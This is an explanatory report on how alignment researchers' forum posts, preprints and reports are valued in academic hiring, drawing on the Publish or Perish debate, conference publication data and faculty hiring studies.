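# How LessWrong posts, Alignment Forum posts and preprints count in academic careers, and whether alignment researchers can still move to universities

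## What alignment researchers publish and how universities classify it

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Much of the field grew up outside universities, in non-profits, AI companies and online communities, and its researchers publish everything from forum posts to journal articles. Universities classify this work mainly by whether it has passed peer review, in which an editor or conference committee asks experts to assess a work before accepting it. An archival publication is a peer-reviewed paper that appears in a journal or conference proceedings as the permanent version of record. Universities base hiring and promotion largely on archival publications. A researcher who has mostly written forum posts, preprints and organizational reports has an informal record, and how much that record counts at a university depends on who reads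 it and for what purpose.

### From forum post to journal article

The least formal output is the forum post, which an author publishes on a discussion site and readers judge afterwards by voting and commenting. Non-profits and companies publish organizational reports on their own websites. These include system cards, in which AI companies describe their tests of a new model. Colleagues usually read a report before release, and the organization may invite outside readers, but it chooses those readers itself and can publish the report even if they object.

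A preprint is a complete paper posted on a public server, which in this field is nearly always arXiv. The server's moderators check whether a submission is on topic and has the form of a scholarly paper, but not whether its results are right. Researchers submit workshop papers to small meetings that usually run alongside a large conference. Reviewers read these papers quickly and set a fairly low bar for acceptance.

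Several reviewers assess each paper submitted to the main conference, and a senior reviewer, the area chair, weighs their verdicts. According to a 2026 LessWrong post, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, the three leading machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) have accepted between 20 and 30% of submissions since 2019. At journals, an editor and a few referees assess each paper, often over several rounds of revision.

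| Output | Who checks it | When | Trace of the check | Archival? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum post | Readers, through votes and comments | After publication | Public score and comment thread | No |
| Organizational report | Colleagues, sometimes invited outsiders | Before release | Often only a line of thanks | No |
| Preprint | Server moderators, for topic and form only | Before posting, usually within days | Dated, versioned identifier | No |
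| Workshop paper | A few reviewers, briefly | Before the meeting | A place on the list of accepted papers | Usually not |
| Conference paper | Several reviewers and an area chair | Over some months before the conference | A place in the proceedings; at some conferences, public reviews | Yes in computer science, rarely elsewhere |
| Journal article | An editor and a few referees | Before publication, over months or more than a year | A permanent citation; the reports mostly stay confidential | Yes |

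In academic use, an archival paper has had its one publication, and its authors may not submit it to another venue as new work. Researchers can therefore present a non-archival paper at a workshop in summer and send a fuller version to a main conference in autumn. The term misleads newcomers because no university counts a preprint as archival, even though arXiv keeps every version indefinitely.

The same work can appear in several of these forms. Kirchner, Smith, Thibodeau and colleagues (2022) analyzed the alignment literature in *Researching Alignment Research*, a preprint on arXiv. They also published an abridged version as a forum post, *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*, in which they ask anyone who uses the data to cite the preprint. However, the preprint's title appears in the post as "Understanding AI alignment research", which differs from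 the title in the arXiv listing. A publisher would have fixed a single title and citation for an archival paper.

### LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

LessWrong is a public discussion site that grew out of a community interested in human reasoning and, from its early days, in the dangers of advanced AI. Anyone can open an account, though moderators screen newcomers' first posts. Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and votes from users with high standing on the site count for more. The total is the post's karma, and authors accumulate karma too.

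The Alignment Forum is narrower than LessWrong. It replaced the Agent Foundations Forum, which dated from about 2015, according to the entry *AI Alignment Forum* on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. A beta version opened in July 2018, and the site took its present name that October. The LessWrong team runs it, and an independent board with representatives of the main alignment organizations oversees major decisions.

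According to the AI Alignment Forum's 2021 guide, *Welcome & FAQ!*, the forum and LessWrong share one database. Every Alignment Forum post automatically appears on LessWrong, but a LessWrong post appears on the Alignment Forum only if a member or an administrator promotes it. LessWrong shows a combined karma score and a separate Alignment Forum score, while the Alignment Forum shows only its own.

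As a rule of thumb, the AI Alignment Forum welcomes any thought worth raising with a colleague in the lab. Posts can therefore range from what is effectively a finished theoretical paper to a few paragraphs questioning someone else's argument, and both look the same in a list of publications.

A non-member can submit directly to the Alignment Forum, where the post enters a review queue. The administrators promise a decision within three days and at least one sentence explaining any rejection. The text is already public on LessWrong, where anyone can discuss it and the author can edit it, and the administrators may consider the reaction there when deciding. Admission is therefore selective, but it happens after publication and depends mainly on whether the piece suits the site's readers.

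Membership is harder to get. In 2021 about 50 to 100 people could post without review and promote other people's work, and according to the guide, working professionally on alignment, even very well, does not guarantee a place. New members usually receive an offer after several existing members get excited about their posts. In an older thread, *How does one get invited to the Alignment Forum*, an administrator expected people to get in by writing LessWrong comments that earned promotion, by doing alignment work the administrator already knew and thought good, or by attending an event whose participants were to receive membership. A reader later complained in *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership* that access was unfair, and the team answered that it was very unlikely to accept almost any application. Membership is therefore evidence that established alignment researchers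 trust someone's judgment, but a professor in another field would have trouble seeing that, because the criteria are loose and the decisions private.

The guide uses the term "peer review", in quotation marks, for the site's "distributed rating of quality". The comparison has some merit. A good comment thread can be longer and more expert than a referee's report, and unlike most referee reports it is open to everyone. But voters are self-selected, nobody has to read the whole text, and a high score may reflect agreement or good writing as easily as correctness. No one has to certify anything, and the author can ignore every objection.

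The forum post *Review AI Alignment posts* reported that many people in conversations about the health of the alignment field wished it had more of a review process, but its writer hesitated to set up anything official in a field with so few shared standards. LessWrong's annual review, in which users reassess and vote on posts that are at least a year old, is a partial substitute. *An Alignment Journal*, the announcement of a planned peer-reviewed venue, says that forums and preprint servers generally avoid the faults of existing venues "at the expense of quality certification and institutional legitimacy". The journal's founders want it to supply citations, archival records and stable indexing, which let people outside the field judge the standing of a piece of work without reading it.

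### Why computer science counts conferences

In most disciplines, people present work in progress at conferences. Organizers often choose talks from a short abstract, and the finished paper goes to a journal later. A historian or biologist who sees ten conference papers on a CV will tend to count them as ten talks.

Computer science instead publishes mainly through conferences. The big ones ask for full papers, which reviewers judge against one another, and publish the accepted papers in proceedings as the version of record. Speed is a large part of the reason. A conference with a fixed deadline gives a decision in a few months, while a journal can take more than a year, which is a long time in machine learning. Selectivity also mattered. Once the best conferences were rejecting most submissions, acceptance came to count as much as publication in a good journal does in other fields. Many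 computer scientists never write a journal version, and their departments do not expect one.

The convention matters to alignment researchers because they do not all apply to computer science departments. Someone who works on governance may apply to political science or law, and someone who works on the concept of agency may apply to philosophy. A NeurIPS paper would strengthen a CV in computer science, but applicants to these other departments need to explain its significance.

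### Who judges at each step of an academic career

An academic career usually has four stages, although their names and lengths differ between countries. A PhD takes three to six years. Professors in the department select the students, sometimes through a committee and sometimes with the future supervisor having the main say, and a small group of examiners judges the thesis. A postdoc is a research contract of one to three years under a professor, who normally chooses the candidate alone or nearly so. Some people in machine learning skip this stage.

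The next step is a tenure-track post, which in the American system is an assistant professorship. A search committee of academics from the department screens what may be hundreds of applications and reads the CVs, statements and recommendation letters of the candidates it takes seriously. It invites a handful to give talks and be interviewed. The department then votes or advises on whom to hire, and a dean approves the offer.

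Tenure is a permanent appointment, and in the United States the decision usually comes around the sixth year. The candidate submits a record of their work from those years, and the department asks professors at other institutions to assess it in external letters. The department then votes, and the case goes to a college or university committee, the dean and the provost. A candidate who is denied tenure normally has to leave. British universities have no tenure in this sense. They appoint lecturers to open-ended posts with a probation period, and panels decide on promotion later. Funders affect careers at every stage, because a grant can pay for a postdoc and weighs heavily in promotion decisions. Grant panels have their own reviewers.

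More important career decisions involve people who know less about the candidate's field. A professor hiring a postdoc in interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a neural network) can read a candidate's forum posts and judge their quality within an hour. A university-wide tenure committee may include a chemist and a historian, who can't judge the posts themselves and have to rely on letters from experts and on where the work was published.

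### How much alignment work is informal

The usual starting point is a 2022 dataset by Kirchner and colleagues, which contained 2,138 Alignment Forum posts and 707 arXiv papers, a ratio of three to one. The number of posts is plausible, since a year earlier the forum's own guide had given a figure of roughly two thousand. The ratio is harder to interpret because it counts a three-paragraph post the same as a forty-page paper, and the dataset does not separate arXiv papers that later passed peer review from those that never did. Even if all 707 had passed, peer-reviewed papers would have made up only a quarter of the items.

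The arXiv figure is also the less reliable of the two. The team began with an existing bibliography from early 2020 and conservatively added papers by hand. This collection seemed to show that the number of alignment papers on arXiv had fallen in recent years. The team doubted this, so they trained a classifier to tell alignment papers from the papers they cite, ran it over arXiv's artificial intelligence category, and added everything that scored above 75%. The expanded collection showed a rapid increase instead. A ratio based on the hand-built collection therefore probably overstates the forum's share.

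Their breakdown by topic may be more useful than the total. They used a language model for scientific text to convert each title and abstract into a vector, then grouped the vectors into five clusters. One cluster, which they labelled alignment foundations, covers attempts to develop formal concepts for thinking about present and future AI systems. It held most of the field's seminal work, appeared mostly on the Alignment Forum, and had its articles spread most unequally among researchers. In a small survey the same year, *Results from a survey on tool use and workflows in alignment*, about half of the respondents shared their research mainly on the Alignment Forum, which is consistent with the forum's importance in the first study. Only 22 people answered, and the survey was announced in an online post, so it probably over-sampled forum readers.

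There is much better recent data on peer-reviewed papers than on other publications. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS from 2019 to 2026, and classified 2,328 as AI safety. There were 9 such papers in 2019, 48 in 2022, 744 in 2025 and 999 in 2026, not yet including that year's NeurIPS. The category is broader than alignment and includes, for example, 298 papers on adversarial robustness, a model's resistance to inputs designed to fool it.

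The papers are spread unevenly across topics, in a pattern that fits the 2022 clusters. There are 657 on interpretability and 457 on alignment training, but only 27 on agent foundations, the closest match to the forum-heavy cluster, and 9 on control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned. A researcher's chance of having archival papers therefore depends a good deal on the topic.

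The growth has also come mostly from outside the dedicated safety organizations. In 2019, five of the nine papers had a link to a safety organization, program or funder on the team's list. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose full text the team could retrieve had such a link, though the team thinks it missed around a tenth of them. Still, 150 papers is a substantial number for part of a year, and some people in the independent ecosystem clearly do get through peer review. MATS, a training program for new alignment researchers, had the most papers of any organization on the list, with 48 over the whole period.

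Nobody seems to have published a count from 2025 or 2026 that compares the informal work with these papers. The conference team left out workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, but acknowledged that much safety research appears there and named preprints and forum posts as possible additions. Another survey, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, went through every alignment paper on arXiv and every Alignment Forum post, but condensed them into a guide of about 800 links. The share of current alignment work that never passes peer review is therefore unknown. The three-to-one ratio from 2022 is a poor estimate of it, because the number of safety papers at the three conferences rose more than fifteenfold between 2022 and 2025.

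## Why much alignment work never reaches peer review

Some alignment researchers decided early on that papers were the wrong medium for their work, and the organizations that now fund and hire in the field have given them little reason to reconsider. Others would like to publish but think their time is better spent on research.

### The founding arguments

Alignment researchers were working outside journals before the Alignment Forum existed. In the early 2010s the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), studied "Friendly AI", meaning advanced AI that reliably benefits humanity. After the Institute published a batch of papers, the LessWrong user Alyssa Vance objected that papers were a bad way to discuss the subject. Vance argued that ideas about Friendly AI depended on long chains of earlier ideas, and that nobody could build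 on an idea until it was public. A paper took months to write and more months to publish, while a LessWrong essay drew comments within hours. Vance also complained about paywalls, tiny readerships and an academic career track that removed anyone with unconventional views.

Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Institute, replied in *Academic papers are a terrible way to discuss Friendly AI*, a title that repeats Vance's charge. He agreed that almost all the discussion happened elsewhere, on mailing lists and forums and in person. A three-hour conversation with colleagues the day before had covered more ground than a 20-page paper could, because they shared so much background that nobody had written up. He still wanted the Institute to go on publishing, because busy scientists used peer review to decide what to read, and writing a paper forced him to be clear and to give references that readers could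 check. But the Institute would not spend thirty hours on revisions for a journal if it thought they did not improve the paper.

The founders of the Alignment Forum announced it in October 2018, and the EA Forum entry reproduces part of the announcement. Their first priority was to avert a catastrophe from unaligned AI, and they thought an online hub for researchers was the best contribution they could make. They wrote that two decades earlier they might have invested in a conference or journal, but they expected a forum to offer faster and "more comprehensive forms of peer-review" and to help the field settle its standards and methods. They estimated that the field had 50 to 100 people, with no site designed for them to talk to one another.

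They had also asked 34 people invited to test the site to rate from one to five how often they wanted to see various kinds of post. New machine learning research scored 4.2. Informal discussion of methods and background assumptions scored 4.1, though few journals would publish much of it.

The argument for skipping peer review was reasonable when the field had about a hundred people. They could read and judge one another's work themselves, so a journal's acceptance added little information. The argument is weaker now that most safety papers at the main conferences come from people with no link to the original community.

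The forum's 2021 guide nevertheless advised newcomers to read four introductory series of posts, then write up some thoughts and share them on LessWrong for feedback. Its advice on getting started ended there. One reader who found the guide in late 2021 commented that it was the first clear advice they had come across and that they had taken it quite literally.

### Krueger's complaint

David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, made the best-known case against this habit in *Publish or Perish* (2023), a short LessWrong post. The year before, he had urged several people in the non-academic part of AI safety to write up their work properly and submit it to machine learning venues. He retold the conversations as a single stylized dialogue, in which the other side gave three reasons for not publishing:

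- Everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them.
- They did not know how to write machine learning papers.
- They were all too busy, and nobody wanted to do it.

Krueger replied to the first two that strangers with useful expertise might join in if the work reached them, and that researchers could learn the format or hire someone who knew it. His only reply to the third was that the incentives were wrong, and he concluded that funders should make their money conditional on "legible outputs", meaning work that outsiders can read and assess.

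Krueger also raised a suspicion he called cynical, that not publishing is a good way to build a moat around one's research. He argued that anyone who wants to work on the topic then has to talk to the people who started it, and those people need not worry that somebody with more skill and experience will show their work to be wrong or obsolete. He said in a footnote that he was not accusing anyone of bad motives.

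The post rests on a few remembered conversations. It establishes that some people gave these reasons, but not how common they were.

Several commenters disputed the idea of a moat. One pointed out that anyone can read an Alignment Forum post for free, while many journals charge for access and publish prose that is harder to read. Another thought that researchers who post only on LessWrong are more exposed, because others can take their ideas without citing them. The same person suggested a simpler explanation, that either papers aren't worth the effort or researchers exaggerate the effort because formatting and review are boring. Krueger answered that, whatever researchers intended, their behavior shielded them from competition, and that more competition would push them to write for outsiders.

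The simpler explanations seem more likely to me than a hidden motive, since a researcher who wanted to keep rivals out probably wouldn't post the work publicly. Krueger's point about effects is more convincing.

A commenter who had shown LessWrong articles to people working in machine learning reported that these readers could not understand the articles, or assumed that an author they had never heard of was unknown for good reason. Jargon can unintentionally keep outsiders away, even from articles that are free to read.

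One commenter raised a different objection to the funding proposal, noting that thousands of academics already depend on legible outputs for their funding and asking what would change if funders added a dozen more. Someone replied that nobody pays those thousands to produce the right kind of output. That is true of much academic research, but a funder who applies the rule still has to know which informal work is worth the extra effort.

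### What a paper costs the field

The fullest defence of not publishing came from a commenter who was apparently Steven Byrnes. In two years of full-time alignment work, which drew heavily on neuroscience, the commenter had written no peer-reviewed papers about alignment. According to his LessWrong profile, Byrnes is a physicist by training who works on alignment with a focus on brain algorithms.

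He argued that the effort a paper takes varies between people and projects, whereas Krueger seemed to assume that almost everyone was making the same mistake. He did not claim that papers are worthless. He distinguished actual progress from signs of progress that others can easily recognize. Researchers get jobs, grants and status for the signs, so they already have a reason to neglect the progress, and academics complain about colleagues who oversell results or split them into too many papers.

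He then divided a researcher's work into three activities: figuring things out, explaining them to people already worried about AI catastrophe, and explaining them to the machine learning community. For some projects, he thought, getting into a conference would cut the time spent on the first two by half or more, and the loss would be greater still if the researcher chose a different project to suit the referees. Safety researchers employed by computer science departments were already explaining things to the machine learning community all the time. He compared this with climate science, where he would want modelers to spend most of their time improving models with other modelers.

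He also thought that he could reach outsiders without papers. He wrote some posts for neuroscientists, asked researchers for comments on drafts that discussed their work, and emailed others with questions about their work. He was confident that far more neuroscientists knew his ideas than would have if he had spent the same hours on journal articles. Researchers sometimes told him that he might be the first person, apart from collaborators and referees, to read their papers closely. This is his own estimate of his influence. A commenter who disagreed with him on the main question accepted it, but called him unusually proactive and noted that he had a PhD, which many others in the community lack.

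That commenter, apparently David Manheim, who writes both peer-reviewed papers and forum posts, thought Byrnes was doing the wrong calculation. Publication is a public good, because most of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose a paper takes effort *c* and brings a benefit *b* to its author and *B* to everyone else. A self-interested author publishes only if *b* > *c*, so papers with *c* between *b* and *b* + *B* go unpublished even though the field as a whole would gain from them.

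Byrnes's argument still partly holds, because research is also a public good. If writing the paper displaces research that would have been worth *R* to other people, the field gains only if *b* + *B* > *c* + *R*. Byrnes and Manheim therefore disagree about the sizes of *B* and *R*. Byrnes thought *R* was often large, but Manheim thought researchers overrate it, because they can easily believe they are making progress when referees would quickly show that the work is half thought through or repeats something already known. He also worried that people who had never written a peer-reviewed paper could not weigh the trade-off properly, and might never learn the skills to move to academic outlets later.

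Nobody in the thread had measured either quantity. The two both thought that putting a paper on arXiv brings many of the benefits of publication without the burden of review, although Manheim noted that authors get less feedback that way.

### Whether forums criticize work better than referees

One commenter who had just moved from neuroscience to publishing on LessWrong thought the forum far superior to journals. The commenter argued that a post generates much more shared analysis in the same time because readers discuss it in public, while experts discuss journal articles in private. They also called waiting for referees "an insane slowdown on the exchange of ideas".

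Research on peer review gives some support to the complaint. Aczel et al. (2025), in *The present and future of peer review*, describe its reliability as low because reviewers of the same work often disagree. Trueblood et al. (2025), in *The misalignment of incentives in academic publishing and implications for journal reform*, argue that journals' role in recording knowledge conflicts with their role in establishing credentials. Raffel's *Throwback Thursday* concludes that machine learning authors who want as many acceptances as possible should write many middling papers and resubmit each one until it gets in by chance. An alignment researcher who avoids that system loses less scientific feedback than the official description of peer review suggests.

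Even where refereeing is bad, forum comments may be no better. The founders of *An Alignment Journal* accept that online distribution is extremely fast and that a few pieces attract deep scrutiny, but they describe the feedback as "extremely uneven and illegible", with expert review often missing for all but the most popular work. Academia treats such reviewing as informal, so experts get little credit for it. A commenter on *Review AI Alignment posts* doubted that a forum-based review would engage with details, saying that comments on existing posts rarely did and that typical commenters did not know enough machine learning to judge a technical paper.

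In *Arguing about LessWrong's engagement*, a participant recalls an academic who posted a theoretical result about alignment on LessWrong. The result had the form "if x, then y", and readers kept telling him that x was false, although theorists often learn something from assumptions that do not hold. He asked what the point of engaging was and, as far as the participant knows, never worked on alignment again. The account is second-hand and gives only one side, but it describes fast, public criticism that was useless to the person receiving it.

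### The argument from speed

Publishing quickly has become more important as AI development has accelerated. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety organization Apollo Research, says in *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, that even the fastest conferences take about three months, and that three months at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. An evaluation of a new model may therefore be out of date before reviewers read it.

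Machine learning researchers of all kinds post a preprint first and send the paper to a conference afterwards, so early release doesn't by itself explain why much alignment work is never submitted. The difference is in what researchers gain from submitting. Adam Gleave, who founded the safety organization FAR.AI, told Transformer that people have usually seen the big conference papers on Twitter already, so there is less incentive to publish if one's standing depends on attention there. An academic still needs the acceptance for a CV, but a researcher at a non-profit may not.

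Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, describes a more radical version, in which someone who expects artificial general intelligence within two years might feel there is no time to stand around writing. On that forecast, building a record for a tenure decision six or more years away makes little sense. If the forecast is wrong, though, the researcher is left with a thin publication record.

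Researchers at AI companies only partly control whether they publish. According to Transformer, companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind began restricting what staff could publish around 2022, as they commercialized their products. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who combed through papers and blog posts, mostly concerned with how they would look. Researchers who expected a refusal had less reason to start a project. Because these controls also cover blog posts, they can reduce informal as well as formal publication.

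### The cost of insularity

Transformer mainly criticizes a small community for giving up outside scrutiny in exchange for speed and familiarity. It says the community's ideas get less testing than they need, its research concentrates on a few topics, and some outsiders distrust the results. Transformer's primary funder is Coefficient Giving, which also funds much of AI safety, so the criticism does not come from a hostile outsider.

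The most specific evidence concerns duplicated work. Researchers in natural language processing, the older field that studies how computers handle human language, complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability rarely engage with mainstream venues and tend to reinvent existing methods. A commenter on *Publish or Perish* made the same complaint about "semiotic physics", a LessWrong project that applied the mathematics of complex dynamics to language models as though nobody had tried it before. A competent referee would probably catch this kind of mistake, but forum readers with the same background as the author could easily miss it.

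Transformer also cites researchers who compare studies of scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with the flawed ape-language research of fifty years ago. They note that a small, overlapping set of authors wrote most of the papers that report such behavior, and that those authors already expected dangerous AI soon. The overlap is a good reason to want referees from outside the group, though it does not make the findings wrong.

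Academics were partly responsible for the separation. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most of them dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. Alignment researchers who expected such referees had a sensible reason not to submit. That reason is weaker now, since Saphra also calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in academia. *EA organizations should pay experts to peer review* (2026), a post on the EA Forum, argues that the outside world can be persuaded if organizations are willing to follow its rules. About two years after Krueger's post appeared, a reader who reviewed it thought the community had already moved significantly in that direction.

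### Why the ecosystem seldom penalizes a missing record

Most of these researchers work outside universities and AI companies, at non-profits, in training programs or with individual funding. Government agencies have shown limited interest in funding alignment, so this work depends on philanthropists, many with ties to effective altruism. According to Transformer, Coefficient Giving alone has put more than $205 million into groups working on advanced AI since January 2024. The same circle of donors supports training programs such as MATS and ARENA. Funders and researchers often work in the same few buildings, so a funder can ask people who have read a researcher's posts how good that researcher is.

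Hiring works similarly. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who recently vetted applicants for his team, Dovetail, told Transformer that taking on someone he already knows is much easier, because he has to check a stranger from scratch. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, has hired from Coefficient Giving and other organizations linked to effective altruism. A well-received forum post can make a newcomer known to these people within days. Byrnes has more than 20,000 karma on LessWrong and is a research fellow at Astera.

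Alignment organizations don't require publication, but they don't punish it either, and some, including MATS, publish a good deal. In his exchange with Vance, Muehlhauser wrote that academics spend hundreds of hours on revisions because their careers depend on their advisors and on particular journals, while the careers of his own researchers did not.

A researcher who skips peer review saves time immediately and may lose nothing for years, because colleagues know the work and the next grant or job may come through people who have read it. The lack of peer-reviewed papers starts to matter when the researcher applies to a university, where the people reading the application may never have heard of the Alignment Forum.

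## How search committees read an informal record

Several groups read an application for a tenure-track post, and they spend very different amounts of time on it. A hypothetical candidate has a PhD in machine learning from a mid-ranked American university and has spent three years at an alignment non-profit. She has two conference papers from her PhD. At the non-profit she wrote three preprints, one of which has about 150 citations, and about twenty forum posts. She is applying for an assistant professorship in computer science at an American research university.

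### The advert and the first screening

Universities advertising academic jobs usually ask for a PhD, a CV, research and teaching statements, and the names of at least three referees. They describe the research they want in broad terms, such as a strong record or clear promise, and seldom set a minimum number of papers, so a typical advert doesn't rule out a candidate who has a PhD but few formal publications.

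Her years outside a university need not look odd either. Amato, Daescu and colleagues (2025) report in *Hiring and Promotion Guidance for Computing Researchers* that 33% of new assistant professors in 2024 had done a postdoc, up from 15% in 2018, and 30% had come straight from a PhD, down from 38%. The rest, more than a third, presumably came from companies, laboratories or other faculty posts.

A candidate can list everything she has written, ideally with refereed papers, preprints and other writing under separate headings. A reader who finds a forum post among the conference papers may start to doubt the rest of the list.

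An informal record helps least in the first screening. If a department receives 300 applications, a committee member who gives each one five minutes needs 25 hours to read them all once. Readers with so little time look at the research area, the PhD university, the adviser and the names of the venues. They notice her two conference papers immediately. Her preprints suggest that she has stayed active, and the 150 citations help if she lists the number on her CV, because few people will look it up. The forum posts add nothing unless somebody on the committee already reads the forum.

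The evidence on how people handle this task is better in biology than in computer science. *A survey of how biology researchers assess credibility* covers 485 researchers who had served on grant, hiring or promotion committees. Although 82% thought it very or extremely important to assess a candidate's research outputs, only 56% were very or extremely satisfied with their ability to do so. According to Times Higher Education's *Journal impact factors still exert 'undue influence'* (2026), most of them fell back on journal impact factors, which measure how often other work cites a journal's articles, and on similar outside signals to judge both the trustworthiness and the strength of the work. In computer science, a tired reader can use conference names in the same way.

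### What predicts where computer scientists get hired

In *Systematic inequality and hierarchy in faculty hiring networks*, Clauset, Arbesman and Larremore (2015) recorded the PhD university and current employer of nearly 19,000 tenured or tenure-track faculty in computer science, business and history. They ranked the universities so that as few faculty as possible worked somewhere ranked above their PhD university. Only 9 to 14% did, depending on the discipline. A quarter of the universities had trained 71 to 86% of the faculty.

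Some of this pattern is automatic, because the ranking comes from the hiring data and any set of appointments has a ranking that fits it best. But the team compared the result with randomized networks and found that the real hierarchy was steeper.

Publications also matter. *Gender, Productivity, and Prestige in Computer Science Faculty Hiring Networks* (Way, Larremore and Clauset, 2016) combined hiring outcomes with publication records for 2,659 faculty at the 205 PhD-granting computer science departments in the United States and Canada to model which universities hired which candidates. The two features that most improved the model's predictions were the relative prestige of the training and hiring universities and the candidate's scholarly productivity. Adding gender to these and other features did not significantly reduce the model's errors, though men and women differed in productivity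 and in how often they had done a postdoc.

The concentration extends beyond computing. *Quantifying hierarchy and dynamics in US faculty hiring and retention* (Wapman, Zhang, Clauset and colleagues, 2022) covers 295,089 faculty at 368 American universities from 2011 to 2020. About a fifth of universities had trained 80% of the faculty with American PhDs.

For the hypothetical candidate, the most important limitation of these datasets is that they include only people who got jobs, so they can't be used to estimate the chance that someone with two conference papers gets any post. They also record the university but not the adviser. Well-known advisers usually work at prestigious universities, so some of the university's apparent effect may come from the adviser's letters and contacts.

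PhD prestige probably also deserves less weight than it gets. *Productivity, prominence, and the effects of academic environment* (Way, Morgan, Larremore and Clauset, 2019) compared matched pairs of early-career computer scientists and found that where they worked drove their later productivity, while where they trained did not. A committee that screens by PhD university may therefore be using a poor guide to future output. The candidate is still judged by it and can't change it, since she finished her PhD before she wrote her first forum post.

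### Close reading

Perhaps thirty applications pass the screening. Committee members then divide them up and read the statements and a few papers carefully. From this stage on, a candidate's preprints can make a real difference.

The Computing Research Association (CRA), which represents nearly 300 North American departments, laboratories and companies, has long urged committees to rely more on reading candidates' work and less on counting publications. In *Incentivizing Quality and Impact*, Friedman and Schneider (2015) recommended emphasizing a small number of high-quality publications or artifacts such as software and datasets. Their committee worked on the memo for 18 months and, according to CRA, interviewed more than 75 heads of academic and industry units. Informatics Europe's *CRA recommendations for hiring, promotion and tenure* reproduces the hiring advice, which is to judge candidates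 on their top one or two publications, together with the research statement and the other usual materials.

A committee that follows this advice needs only one or two good papers from her, and it could decide that the preprint with 150 citations is one of them.

In the later CRA guidance, which covers venues in more detail, Amato and colleagues call venue quality "useful, but not definitive" as a measure of a paper's impact, because good venues publish some unimportant papers and weaker venues publish some important ones. They recognize that researchers in fast-moving areas may need to share work on arXiv before review, and that a preprint may collect more citations than the reviewed version. They ask authors and reviewers to link the two versions and draw attention to the reviewed one.

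That advice assumes that a reviewed version will eventually exist, but the preprints in an informal record were usually never submitted anywhere. Amato's group also warn that someone can use preprints and dubious journals to build an impressive-looking publication list that contains little of value. A close reader who has seen such lists will want to know why three years of work at the non-profit produced no refereed paper. The candidate can explain this in one sentence of her research statement, for example by saying that her team released its safety evaluations on the same schedule as the models it tested. If she says nothing, the reader may assume that referees rejected the work.

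At this stage, a forum post is most useful to a candidate as material for her research statement. She can describe the post's claim, how someone later tested it and who used the result, and include a link. Submitting the post itself as a sample publication is risky, because the reader would have to judge an unfamiliar kind of document, possibly full of the community's jargon, with no sign that anyone had vetted it. A karma score would not help, since few academics would know whether 90 is high.

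### How far evaluators discount preprints

The best-known recent data on this question come from an early 2025 survey of about 1,800 biomedical scientists in North America. *Science* covered the survey in a 2026 article, *Career effects of preprints get mixed reviews from biomedical researchers*. The underlying study appears to be *Researchers' use and perceptions of preprints*, itself a preprint on the biology server bioRxiv.

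MiroMind's *How will preprints change citation and tenure decisions?*, an AI-written digest of both, gives two sets of numbers:

- Among respondents involved in funding, hiring or tenure decisions, more than 60% gave more credit to peer-reviewed papers than to preprints, and fewer than 12% credited both equally.
- About 55 to 56% gave preprints less credit in faculty job applications and in tenure reviews, while roughly 6 to 8% gave them the same credit or more.

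The digest attributes the second set to "a broader survey" but cites the same preprint for it, so the two sets may be the same answers divided differently. An AI-written digest is also a weak source for exact percentages. Both sets show the same pattern, though, and it fits the biology survey. In *A survey of how biology researchers assess credibility*, 81% of participants rated peer-reviewed publications as very or extremely important, while 40% said the same about judging whether preprints are credible.

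This discount is probably smaller in machine learning. Biomedical researchers have less experience with preprints and more reason to fear them, since a wrong result can reach patients. 72news.ru's *Число научных препринтов выросло на четверть за год* (2026), citing Nature, reports that in a 2021–22 survey about 65% of physicists and astronomers planned to post most of their future papers as preprints, against fewer than 10% of researchers in medicine. Paul Ginsparg, the founder of arXiv, has said that a crackpot theory of cosmology does no lasting harm if it gets out. Machine learning is much closer to physics in this respect. Almost everyone on a machine learning committee posts preprints and would find it strange to hold one against a candidate.

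The reason for discounting preprints probably carries over to computer science. MiroMind quotes a respondent who said that "nobody has time to read preprints from 30 candidates" and that committees therefore used journal publications. A computer science committee with thirty candidates left has the same problem. Preprints are also normal in machine learning, so the committee learns very little from the existence of one, whereas an acceptance distinguishes one candidate from another.

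There is some evidence on whether evaluators are right to discount preprints. 72news.ru also reports that Ruslan Rust, a neuroscientist at the University of Southern California, and his colleagues used AI to compare about 73,000 biomedical preprints with their reviewed versions. The main conclusions changed substantially in only 10% of cases. But the team compared only abstracts, and only for preprints that journals had accepted. The study supports giving credit to preprints on their way to a journal. It doesn't cover preprints that were never submitted, which make up most of the hypothetical candidate's recent work.

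Norms in biomedicine are moving toward preprints. NIH, the main American funder of biomedical research, announced on 3 December 2026 that it would soon issue a draft policy proposing that all the researchers it supports share their results on preprint servers. Excelsior University's *Institutional Advocacy* reproduces hiring policies that campaigners have drafted for universities to adopt. The ambitious version would have universities consider preprints without any peer review, while the version meant to be easy to adopt asks for an associated review. Even these campaigners, then, expect many universities to insist on some peer review.

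### Letters

Recommendation letters may arrive before or after the committee reads a candidate's work closely, depending on the department. Amato and colleagues recommend about three letters for hiring, and they expect the writers to know all of a candidate's scholarly work, including software and datasets. A letter can therefore give a forum post standing that it lacks by itself. If a professor writes that a post changed what her own students work on, the committee has an expert's judgment of the post in a format it is used to weighing.

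Finding the right letter writers is difficult because someone who has spent three years at a non-profit may be best known to colleagues there, whom the committee may not have heard of. CRA's guidance treats researchers at leading industry and government laboratories as suitable evaluators, but it does not discuss independent safety organizations. A director at such an organization can describe the candidate's work in more detail than anyone else, but a committee will probably give more weight to a professor whose papers it has read. Our candidate would do well to get letters from her PhD adviser, a professor who has used her preprints, and one colleague from the non-profit.

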